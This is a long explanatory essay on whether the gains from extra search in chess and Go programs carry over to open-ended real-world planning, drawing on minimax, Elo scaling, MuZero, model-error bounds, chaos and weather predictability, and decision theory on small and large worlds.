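# Do the returns to search in games carry over to open-ended planning in the real world?

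## What search does in a game, and what it would mean for its returns to transfer

Computer programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves largely by search, which means generating possible continuations, judging where each one leads and comparing the results. Their play has improved fairly regularly as the computation available for search has grown by many orders of magnitude. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite this record when they discuss what a very capable AI could achieve by thinking longer about a real-world problem, such as how to run a company, win a war or design its own successor. They disagree about whether the extra thinking would achieve little or a great deal.

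Both camps make a claim about the returns to search, meaning how much better the chosen actions become when the computation spent on search grows by a given factor. Both apply a result about games to open-ended planning, where nobody has supplied in advance the full list of options, the rules or the measure of success. Whether the result still holds there depends on why search works so well in games, and the choice of a single chess move shows most of the reasons.

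### How a chess program chooses a move

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described the method before any machine could run it well. His design has two parts. The first lists every legal move, works out the position each would produce, lists the opponent's replies to each, and so on. This requires a simulator, which is whatever the planner uses to work out what would follow from an action. In chess, the rules serve as the simulator. The second part is an evaluator, which assigns a number to a position. Shannon's crude evaluator counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

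The program needs an evaluator because it cannot play every line out to the end. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. Shannon worked out that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The program therefore stops after a few moves and scores the positions it has reached.

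*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives a tree small enough to work by hand. White has three possible moves, here called A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The evaluator has scored the nine resulting positions, with higher scores better for White.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
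| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

Black will pick the reply with the lowest score, so A and C are each worth 1 to White and B is worth 2. White plays B. A player who hoped for the best outcome would choose A or C, which each have a reply scoring 6, and a player who averaged the replies would choose C. Against a competent opponent, either player would end up with 1. Programmers call White's procedure minimax. In a deeper tree it repeats, taking the lowest score wherever Black moves and the highest wherever White moves, until the position at the top has a value.

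The number of positions to score grows quickly with depth. With a branching factor of ten (the average number of moves considered at each step), looking four half-moves ahead means scoring 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Much of that work is unnecessary, as the same small tree shows. When the program reaches C, it has already calculated that B guarantees a 2. The first reply to C scores 1, so C cannot be worth more than 1, and the program can skip the other two replies without changing its choice. Plaat calculates that this method, alpha-beta pruning, can at best cut a million end positions to about a thousand, which lets a program look twice as far ahead in the same time. Modern engines also skip moves that only look unpromising. The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, report that at a depth of 50 half-moves version 15.1 considers on average about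 1.5 moves at each step. As a result, the engine sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

### The regular gains

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. The gap between two players' ratings determines their expected scores in a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If the gap is D rating points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%, which is ten times the lower-rated player's expected score.

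Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs from 1990 onwards. They found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of roughly 240 Elo points in both games. But the later programs were also better written, so these data don't isolate the effect of computing power. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* does so by running a single engine, Stockfish 8, with less and less computation. Its rating fell from about 3,400 under tournament conditions to about 3,000 with the computation available on a 1997 desktop computer.

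Multiplying computation by a fixed factor brings roughly equal gains in playing strength partly because it adds a fixed amount of search depth. If the number of positions grows by a factor b with every extra half-move, a program that can examine N positions reaches a depth of about log N / log b. Multiplying N by ten therefore adds the same depth whether the program was looking four half-moves ahead or fourteen. With b at 30, it adds about two thirds of a half-move, or about one and a third with ideal pruning. If each extra half-move is also worth a similar number of Elo points, the plot of Elo against the logarithm of computation is a straight line. That similarity has been observed in these games, but no theorem guarantees it. Plaat notes that minimax does not smooth out errors in the evaluator, and that a deeper search can in principle magnify them and choose worse moves, although this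 seldom happens in practice.

Four features of board games make all this possible.

1. A perfect simulator. When the program works out the position after a knight move, it is right every time, and it is still right forty moves deep.
2. Fixed rules. The pieces move the same way throughout, checkmate remains the goal, and the position on the board is the whole of the situation.
3. Cheap evaluation. Stockfish's evaluator scores a position in less than a microsecond, and when a game ends nobody can dispute the result.
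4. A bounded set of moves. The action space, meaning the set of actions open to the planner at a given moment, has 20 members at the start of a chess game and a few dozen later on, and the program can list them all.

Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and its goal are sharply defined. The worked example illustrates how much search depends on these definitions. Suppose Black had a fourth reply to B, scoring −5, that the program had failed to list. B would then be White's worst move, and further work on the other nine positions would not reveal it.

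### Three things that might transfer

Someone who expects the returns to search in games to carry over to the real world could mean any of three things. The first is that the curve of skill against computation keeps its shape, so that skill rises by an equal amount each time computation is multiplied by the same factor. The second is that the curve keeps its slope, so that each gain is about as large as in chess. The third is that a unit of skill is as useful outside the game as the speaker imagines it is inside. People often conflate these claims, but any one of them can be true without the others.

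Suppose a delivery firm uses software to plan each day's routes. Each evening it compares the plan with one the same software made using less computation and records which was cheaper, so it can give both versions Elo ratings. If every tenfold increase in computation adds 24 points, the returns have the same shape as in chess but a tenth of the slope. One increase makes the new plan cheaper on 53% of days instead of 50%, and the firm would need ten such increases, a factor of ten billion, to gain as many points as one increase adds in chess. If each increase instead adds 240 points, the slope matches too, and the plan made with more computation is cheaper on 80% of days. But if the cheaper plan typically saves five dollars of fuel, the firm gains only about three dollars a day, even though both shape and slope have transferred.

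A small advantage can also be worth a lot. If two companies are bidding for a $100 million contract, an advantage of 24 Elo points raises a bidder's chance of winning from 50% to a little over 53%, which is worth about $3.4 million on average.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report a real case of the slope changing. Their program, MuZero, learns its own simulator instead of receiving the rules. In Go, MuZero matched a program with a perfect simulator even when both searched for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in MuZero's training. In Atari video games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulated continuations per move, so the shape of the returns changed too. The researchers suggest that the learned simulator may have been less accurate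 for Atari. They also found that MuZero played Atari well with almost no search, which suggests that training had already provided much of what search could add.

Even the shape of the returns depends on the scale used to measure them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that Elo is the logarithm of another measure of strength, on which a player with ten times an opponent's strength has ten-to-one odds of winning. Steady growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in strength on that measure. On a third scale, the expected score against an opponent who never improves, the same progress flattens out. Starting from an even match, three tenfold increases in search, each worth 240 Elo points, raise the expected score to 80%, then 94%, then 98%. Fogelson and colleagues observe that a budget smartphone can now beat a world champion at chess, and further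 Elo has almost no value for anyone who only wants to beat human players, though it still has some for developers whose engines compete with other engines.

Domains also differ in how many points there are to gain. Lecture slides from the University at Buffalo count eleven classes of 200 points between an adult beginner at chess and the world champion, but only about two between the weakest and strongest teams in American professional football. (The comparison flatters chess somewhat, since the football league contains no beginners.)

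### Two morals from the same programs

The computer scientist Ed Felten made the best-known sceptical argument from the chess record in a series of posts in January 2018 for the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was disputing the mathematician I. J. Good's claim that a machine more intelligent than any human could design still better machines, so that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years and found that they had risen linearly, even though hardware had improved exponentially and, by his account, so had algorithms. He suggested that the ability to design better machines might grow in the same way.

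Good's intelligence explosion requires greater intelligence to strongly speed up further gains in intelligence. If a machine's rate of improvement were proportional to its intelligence, a machine at a million units would improve a thousand times as fast as one at a thousand units. Felten suggested that the rate might instead be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, in which case the first machine would improve only twice as fast as the second. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, barely faster than linearly. Felten thought this rule very plausible, though he did not claim to know that machine design follows it, and argued that it left the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

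Readers objected that Felten could have plotted the exponential of Elo and got an exponential curve. In the follow-up, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can rescale a straight line into a curve, but argued that the choice should depend on which scale best captures what we mean by skill. For chess, Felten kept Elo because chess officials had adopted it, and used it to divide players into evenly spaced classes, long before anyone was arguing about AI. Felten also argued that Elo ratings have a ceiling. A player who makes a less than perfect move once every two games plays perfectly in half its games. Against a perfect opponent, it would score half the points in those games, and so at least 25% overall, which puts it at most about 200 Elo below perfection. Felten cited research that placed perfect play near 3,600, when Stockfish was rated about 3,400. Some lists have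 since rated Stockfish above 4,000, though its developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

Those posts are about the shape of the curve. A fourth, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, is about the value of making fewer errors. If a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth W, and a system errs in a fraction e of cases, then each decision is worth R − e(R − W) on average. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% adds a tenth of R − W to that average, while cutting it from 2% to 1% adds a hundredth. On this model, most of the benefit comes soon after the machine overtakes people.

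Other people focus on how far the same programs have surpassed human players. Shannon hoped in 1950 that a solution to chess would help with machines for "strategic decisions in simplified military operations". A 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast with Eric Jang presents AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as a guide to how more general AIs might learn. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also treats chess as evidence about what a stronger mind could do. On this view, the large lead that search and learning eventually produced in games suggests that a machine could gain a similar lead in strategy, business or politics.

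Whether the returns to search carry over matters for both forecasts of AI progress and policy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth, and the returns to extra thinking are one such assumption. Fogelson and colleagues argue that where more skill is always valuable, whoever owns the most computing power can keep a lasting lead. Where the value of skill levels off, they argue, cheap models eventually catch up, and restricting a rival's computing power only delays the rival.

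Commenters on Felten's third post were already arguing about this. One asked what would happen once a machine was better than people at administering a country or an economy, or at other things that "basically boil down to game theory". Another replied that winning at board games does not translate to stock-picking or management, and cited an essay on AlphaGo by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for the point that chess and Go involve no chance, the players can see everything, the moves are discrete, and it is obvious who has won.

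## Perfect simulators: how far ahead it pays to look when the model is wrong

The rules of chess give a program a perfect simulator, and it can return to any earlier position and try another move any number of times. Outside games, a planner usually has to predict the consequences of its actions using a hand-built or learned model. Such models make errors, and the planner often gets only one attempt.

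### What a small error does to a long plan

If a model predicts each step of a plan correctly with probability 0.99, and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting all ten steps of a ten-step plan right and a 37% chance of getting all hundred steps of a hundred-step plan right. At 0.95 per step, those chances fall to 60% and less than 1%.

Many wrong predictions do no harm, however. A delivery planner that expects a red light and meets a green one may still have chosen the best route. The more useful question is how badly the model can misjudge what a plan is worth. The simulation lemma, which the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002, answers it for a planner that follows a fixed policy (a rule giving an action for every situation) and collects a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the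 Simulation Lemma*, give it as:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

- V is the total reward the policy would really earn on average, and V̂ is the total according to the model.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its face value, so the planner in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.
- ε_R is the model's largest error about the reward for a single step.
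- ε_T is its largest error about what happens next. To find it, add up the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next situation. A model that puts 1% of the probability in the wrong place has an ε_T of 0.02, because one outcome has 1% too little and another has 1% too much.

The harm from errors about rewards grows in proportion to the horizon, while the harm from errors about what happens next grows roughly with its square. If a model's rewards are exact and its ε_T is 0.02, its estimate over 10 steps can be off by at most 0.9, when the highest possible total is 10. Over 100 steps the limit is 99 out of 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing.

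That is too pessimistic because, as Lobel and Parr point out, the lemma counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total passes 100%. They prove that the true and predicted probabilities still overlap by at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps, which in this example is again 0.99^t. The bound on the error at the 100-step horizon then falls from 99 to about 50, and they construct a case that reaches the new bound.

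A planner that uses these estimates to choose between options can lose at most twice the error, because the estimate for the best option may be too low and the estimate for another too high. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), which adapts the lemma to AI agents that do machine-learning work, adds that the planner will pick the best option if it beats the runner-up by more than twice the error. A rough simulator is therefore good enough when one option is clearly best, but close choices may need a very accurate one.

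### When a shorter horizon gives better decisions

The lemma covers the worst case. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) tests what typically happens, using 1,000 small random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions. For each problem, a planner learned a model from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions and found the best policy for that model. The researchers scored the policy in the real problem with a discount factor of 0.99, which means a horizon of about 100 steps, but let the planner use a smaller discount factor while planning.

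Planners that considered only the immediate reward did badly, and so did planners that used the full horizon. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below 0.65, which corresponds to looking fewer than three steps ahead.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting. If only the immediate reward counts, a single policy is best, whatever the model predicts about later steps. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be best under one model or another, until almost every policy is a candidate. With so many candidates and little data, a planner tends to pick a policy that looks good because of the model's mistakes. More data helped these planners, but more computation could not have, because they already found the exact optimum for their models.

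The same researchers also tested tree search on RockSample, a puzzle in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, this time with an accurate simulator. A medium search depth was always best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000. With an accurate simulator, more computation made deeper search useful, as it does in chess.

### Programs that learned their own simulator

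MuZero looks like a counterexample. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. AlphaZero was given the rules and used them throughout its search to update the board, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero did all this with a neural network, and consulted the real game only for the legal moves in the current position. The network predicts only what the search needs, which is the reward, the promising moves and the eventual result, so it doesn't have to reproduce the board.

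Its model became this good through extensive practice. For each board game, MuZero's training took a million updates, each on a batch of 2,048 positions from games it had played against itself. For each Atari game, it used 20 billion frames, or about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version designed to use a hundredth of that experience reached a median score about 7 times the human level, against about 20 times for the full version. MuZero practised in the same environment in which the researchers later tested it, and it could start again after every defeat. If the model overrated a line of play, MuZero could try the line, lose, and correct the model, whereas a company can't rerun a failed merger to correct its plan.

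Training with search also removed much of the need to search during testing. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched off parts of MuZero's search in eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small 9×9 board. They scaled the scores so that an untrained program got 0 and the full MuZero got 100. A version that only ever looked one step ahead had a median score of 47. A version that searched fully during training, but not at all when tested, scored 90.

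In a separate comparison, searching at the moment of decision added 7.4 points to the score. Increasing the search to 625 simulated continuations per move, at least twelve times the usual number, left the score 4.7 points below where it had started, possibly because the model's errors had accumulated. With a perfect simulator instead of the learned model, extra search still added only about two points. In most tasks, looking two steps ahead during training worked about as well as looking much further.

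Of the eight tasks, only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the program has to swing a jointed pendulum upright, benefited strongly from search at the moment of decision. This suggests that Go is unusual in how much such search helps.

But the results don't show that planning is useless in new situations, because the trained program had already learned from a vast number of searches in the same environment. Hamrick and colleagues also tested programs on a simplified Pac-Man game with mazes unlike those they had trained on. Search with the perfect simulator helped, though much less than training on the new mazes would have. With the learned model, the gains were slight and vanished after about 125 simulated continuations. The researchers add that their tasks were mostly predictable, with little information hidden from the player.

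### World models for robots

Robotics researchers now train world models, networks that predict how a scene will change when the robot acts. Compounding error remains a problem for these models. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a test that varied only the planning horizon in four simulated control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as at the system's normal horizon of 6, yet performance in three of the tasks was 9% to 86% worse.

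In other experiments, planning failed for reasons other than errors in the model. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, studied robot-arm tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. A planner that looked five steps ahead could reliably tell expert actions from random ones only when its target was at most five to ten steps away. Making the predicting network 81 times larger didn't extend that range. Even with the real simulator in place of the network, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty.

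The problem was the evaluator, which scored each plan by how close it came to the target. An arm may need to move away from the target to get into position for a grasp, and a planner that looks only five steps ahead scores that move poorly because the benefit comes later. On distant goals, a planner with short lookahead and regular replanning succeeded 30% of the time. Looking as far as the goal raised this to 47%, even with an imperfect model, and nearby subgoals taken from an expert's run raised it to 76%.

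Two smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a learned model was still fairly accurate 15 planning steps ahead, three times its planner's search depth. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three models on a navigation task. When the goal was far away, plans made with the two models that predicted single steps most accurately did worse than random actions.

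A planner can also set its own subgoals. The system in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses a coarse model to plan in large jumps and a fine one to plan the movements to the next subgoal. A long plan then involves fewer predictions that could be wrong and fewer combinations to search. Given only a picture of the goal, a real robot arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 70% of trials. With the fine model alone, it never succeeded. In a simulated pushing task, the two methods performed similarly for goals 25 steps away (89% against 84%), but at 75 steps the hierarchical planner succeeded 61% of the time and the other 17%. The hierarchical planner also needed as little as a third of the computation. These gains came from better-organised search, which the usual plots of skill against computation don't measure.

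### Chaos and the price of precision

Better data and better models can reduce all of these errors. In a chaotic system, even a planner who knows the laws of motion perfectly can predict only so far ahead, because small errors about the starting point grow exponentially. An initial error δ grows to about δ × exp(λt) after time t, where λ is the rate at which paths from nearly identical starting points diverge. If a prediction becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the horizon is ln(Δ/δ)/λ. Each tenfold improvement in measurement therefore extends the horizon by the same amount.

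In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. If a player knows the position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the uncertainty after four collisions is about 60 millimetres, more than twice the width of the ball. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four collisions, because four collisions multiply the uncertainty by about 625. Even if the player knew the position to within the width of an atom, the prediction would fail after about a dozen collisions.

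Search depth in chess similarly grows with the logarithm of computation. Chess players can use more computation to look further ahead, but thinking longer about a pinball doesn't improve the measurement of where it started.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that greater intelligence helps little with some tasks because of chaos. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos would limit even a machine with unlimited computing power, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms and chaos can amplify it to everyday size. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games by their headroom, the gap between the best performance so far and the best possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because people already play it perfectly. In chess, machines had plenty of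 room to overtake people. In pinball, nobody, however clever, can plan a shot through more than a few bounces.

The group applies the same reasoning to brains. Where neurons behave chaotically, uncertainty about their activity typically grows severalfold within a few seconds, so even an extremely accurate copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in those respects. The group accepts that much human behaviour is predictable anyway. It also argues that intelligence still helps with chaotic systems, because good rules of thumb for them are hard to find. It doubts computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's conclusion that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over long horizons.

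### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Meteorologists have studied this kind of limit for decades and usually put the limit for weather forecasts at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 study in which errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled every five days. They also cite a 2019 estimate that measuring today's weather ten times more accurately would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes only to about 15 days.

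They challenged the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that learned from past data. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted GraphCast's starting conditions until its forecast matched the weather that actually followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were on average about as large as ordinary errors in estimates of the current weather, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, with more precise arithmetic and a longer period to match, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

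GraphCast can track the real atmosphere for nearly a month from certain starting conditions close to the best available estimates. But Vonich and Hakim could find those conditions only because they knew what had happened next, and their adjustments partly corrected for GraphCast's own faults. Four days ahead, the adjusted conditions cut GraphCast's error by 62%, but cut the error of another learned model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

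Researchers also disagree about what learned models can reveal about the limit. In physics-based simulations, the smallest disturbances grow fastest, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the last. On the standard view, this makes the limit even stricter than the pinball formula implies. Learned models don't show this effect. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may matter little for large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, attribute the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions.

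Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. Forecasts made in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days, while those made in one-hour steps stayed useful for only 2.0 days. But small errors in the one-hour version grew in a way much closer to how they grow in physics-based simulations. The researchers found the same trade-off in a simplified model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained on the full data forecast the slow variables about seven times less accurately than models trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables.

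If they are right, slow error growth in a learned model is weak evidence about the real atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim's result is harder to dismiss on these grounds because they checked it against real weather, but it doesn't yet let forecasters predict any more days ahead. In the Pangu-Weather comparison, as in the robot results, a coarser model was useful further ahead.

### Acting without long predictions

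Many critics of the chaos argument accept that prediction has limits, but deny that successful action needs long predictions. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's post observed that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it and avoids the most chaotic parts of the table. A player who could see and correct the ball after every collision would need to predict only one collision ahead. An uncertainty of a tenth of a millimetre would then grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction. The planner in *HaM-World* also observes the real situation after every step and plans again, so it never needs an accurate prediction 20 steps ahead. AI Impacts itself accepts that people could partly control the weather if they adjusted their interventions daily.

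Another reply is that sensitive systems are easy to steer. If an error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to 60 millimetres in four collisions, so does a deliberate nudge of the same size. A planner with very good measurements could achieve large effects with tiny pushes. But it would have to know the ball's position more precisely than the size of the nudge, or it couldn't tell which way to push. Other commenters pointed out that the influence fades once the planner stops intervening, and that opponents who react quickly may cancel it out.

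The argument from chaos could also seem to rule out things people have already done. People can't predict chaotic systems either, yet they have travelled to the Moon and survived in Antarctica by choosing plans that don't depend on unpredictable details. A more capable planner could do the same. Greater intelligence would add little only if people had already found most of the predictable structure in the world, and chaos theory doesn't show that they have.

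I think the replies succeed against the general claim that chaos makes extra intelligence useless, but they leave a narrower problem.

Feedback helps only when the planner can see the results in time to correct its mistakes. A factory manager who revises the production schedule every morning can correct it hundreds of times a year. A government deciding whether to launch a surprise attack will have few or no chances to correct its plan once the attack has begun, so the quality of its decision depends much more on how far ahead it can predict.

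## Fixed rules: planning when the situation itself is not fully specified

A planner's model can be wrong about how likely something is, or it can leave that thing out. Suppose a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to break a sixth straight in, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. If the cook thinks one egg in a hundred is rotten and the true figure is one in ten, breaking more eggs will eventually reveal the mistake. But if the cook hasn't considered that the gas might be cut off, comparing the three options more carefully won't help, because the cook is assuming in every case that the stove works.

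Chess programs never face the second problem, because the rules cover every situation that can arise on the board.

### Small worlds and large ones

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, used the egg to introduce what became the standard theory of rational choice. The planner lists the possible states of the world and the available acts, works out the outcome of each act in each state, and picks the act with the highest expected value. A whole plan counts as one act, so "break it into the bowl, and have toast if it's rotten" is a different act from "break it into the bowl, and go to a restaurant if it's rotten".

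Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, looking before leaping would mean deciding today on a detailed policy for the rest of one's life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". People instead choose a "small world", a problem simple enough to examine fully before acting. Savage could not give criteria for choosing one, and suspected that the choice depends on judgement and experience.

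The economist Ken Binmore turned the proverbs into definitions. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), he calls a world small if it is always feasible to look before leaping, and large if there are bridges that nobody can cross before reaching them. This distinction doesn't neatly separate games from real life. Binmore calls a game a small world "almost by definition" in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), but Savage wrote that people can't even play chess, or plan a picnic, by examining every possible policy in advance.

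The two remarks are consistent if a world can be large in two ways. Chess has far too many continuations to calculate, but its rules determine all of them. A picnic also has possibilities that nobody has thought of. More computation helps when there are too many possibilities to calculate, but it may not help with those nobody has thought of.

Incompleteness is easy to miss because a small world, as Savage pointed out, ignores distinctions between states rather than leaving states out. "The egg is good" covers both the case where the gas works and the case where it doesn't, so "a six-egg omelette" isn't a certain outcome. In a longer example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. How much he would enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the warm-weather holiday he hopes for, and whether he should buy a car at all depends on whether his family stays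 healthy. If Jones treats "the convertible" as a single outcome, he must give it one value that averages over these possibilities, much as a chess program scores the position where it stops searching.

This averaging can also distort the planner's probabilities. Suppose a warm summer and a cold one are equally likely, and a convertible would be worth three times as much to Jones in a warm one. Offered a choice between a ticket that wins the car if the summer is warm and one that wins it if the summer is cold, he will take the first. Anyone who assumes that the car is worth the same to him in both cases will infer from such choices that he gives a warm summer a 75% chance. Savage proved that a small world can satisfy all his axioms of rational choice and still produce distorted probabilities of this kind, so checking the choices for inconsistencies won't expose the error.

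Binmore defends the distinction between small and large worlds by asking where a planner's probabilities come from. On his reading of Savage, planners imagine every piece of information they might receive, ask what it would be reasonable to believe after each, and adjust these judgements until they fit together. That is impossible in science, where nobody can guess what future theories will have to describe. Binmore writes that nobody would argue that Newton should have explored the possibility that a photon might be in two places at once. In response to the suggestion that experts bring more computing power to such problems, he accepts that they would do better if they tried harder, but thinks that large worlds always exhaust the capacity available.

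He does propose a way to use the old beliefs after a surprise, which is to let them set limits on a new event's probability. The lower limit is the probability of the largest old event that guarantees the new one, and the upper limit is the probability of the smallest old event that must happen if the new one does. Say a shop thinks a delivery has an 80% chance of arriving on time and a 20% chance of arriving late, and then hears that the drivers might strike. If a strike would certainly delay the delivery, its probability is between 0 and 20%. If the shop hears instead about a possible new tariff, which could come in whether or not the delivery is late, the limits are 0 and 100%. To narrow either range, the shop has to find out more about the strike or the tariff, because its old beliefs can't narrow it any further.

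*Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) gives more reason for hope about planning in a large world. An "enlivened" decision tree grows new branches that nobody could have modelled in advance. Economists usually handle unforeseen events by assuming a larger list of possibilities that contains them all, but Hammond drops that assumption. The planner cuts the tree off at some point and estimates the value of whatever lies beyond, as chess engines do. Because the estimate can include the value of flexibility, the planner can allow for surprises without listing them.

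This makes planning possible, but the plan then depends heavily on the estimates. A chess engine's developers can test its estimates in millions of games under the same rules, but a company entering a market that didn't exist last year has no such record to learn from.

### Wicked problems and ill-structured problems

Social planners drew a similar contrast with chess. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, distinguished the "tame" problems of science and engineering from the "wicked" problems of public policy. They gave wicked problems ten properties:

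1. Nobody can state the problem fully before starting to solve it.
2. Nothing marks the point at which the work is finished.
3. Solutions are good or bad, rather than true or false.
4. No immediate or final test shows whether a solution has worked.
5. Every attempt has lasting effects, so planners can't learn by trial and error.
6. Nobody can list all the possible solutions, or all the permitted steps.
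7. Every problem is essentially unique.
8. Every problem can be seen as a symptom of another one.
9. People can explain the problem in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the solution.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong, because other people live with the results.

Their examples of tame problems include finding a checkmate in five moves. The player knows when the problem is solved, can try different lines without penalty, and works with a finite set of rules that covers every situation. A lost game seldom matters to anyone outside it. But a city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. It also can't decide how to reduce street crime until it decides whether the cause is too few police, too few jobs or something else.

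In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) denied that there is a sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, didn't mention Rittel and Webber, but his argument applies to their use of chess. In Simon's account, a well-structured problem has a definite test for a solution and a representation that covers every state and move the solver might consider. If the solver acts on the outside world, the representation must also predict the effects accurately. All this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

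Chess fails the last requirement because, although a best move exists in principle, a program has to choose the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluator. The program can't take back a move, and the opponent may not reply as predicted. Simon concluded that chess is well structured while a player considers a single move but ill structured over a whole game, because the player has to keep redefining the problem.

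Simon argued that people solve ill-structured problems by turning them into a series of well-structured ones. An architect starts with little more than the client's needs and a budget, and could in principle build with anything from granite to ice. But eventually the architect must choose a heating system that will keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, which is a fairly well-defined task. Working on it brings other requirements to mind, which change the problem, and the architect moves on to the next piece. Simon quoted an account of the British navy designing a battleship in the same way, with some fourteen departments each working on a part. He saw no reason to think that AI would need an entirely new kind of mechanism to solve such problems.

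Simon described the method's drawbacks. The parts interact, so a later decision can undo an earlier one, and some requirements may never come to mind. Even good plans and models can't fully predict the finished building. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked.

Simon's argument shows that incomplete problems are open to search, but not that more search brings the same returns as in chess. His solver alternates between working on a well-structured piece of the problem and noticing something that changes the problem. Extra computation helps with the first, while the second depends on memory and outside information. For example, if an architect never learns that the client uses a wheelchair, more time spent refining the design will still produce an unsuitable house.

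His argument also doesn't address Rittel and Webber's fifth property, that every solution to a wicked problem is a one-shot operation. City planners often learn what they should have asked about a freeway only after it is built and hard to change, whereas a chess player can usually recover from a slightly inaccurate move.

### A chess game with changing rules

A chess variant separates these difficulties. Suppose that after every ten moves by each side, a referee announces a new permanent rule. One rule might forbid bishops from capturing, and another might award the game to the first player whose king crosses the board.

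If the referee drew the rules at random from a published list of twenty, the game would still suit an ordinary search program. At each announcement, the program would try all twenty rules and average the results. This would multiply the number of positions by 20, which is less than the 30-fold increase from looking one half-move further ahead when each position offers 30 moves. Search can handle this kind of uncertainty because every possibility is listed in advance.

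Without a list of possible rules, the program can search reliably only as far as the next announcement. Just after an announcement, that is 20 half-moves away, and the program should search as deeply as it can, since a forced checkmate in three moves still wins. It should also examine later positions but give those results less weight. If each new rule has a 30% chance of wrecking a long-term plan, a plan that spans three announcements has only a 34% chance of surviving them. The 30% would itself be a rough estimate, because the program has no list from which to calculate it.

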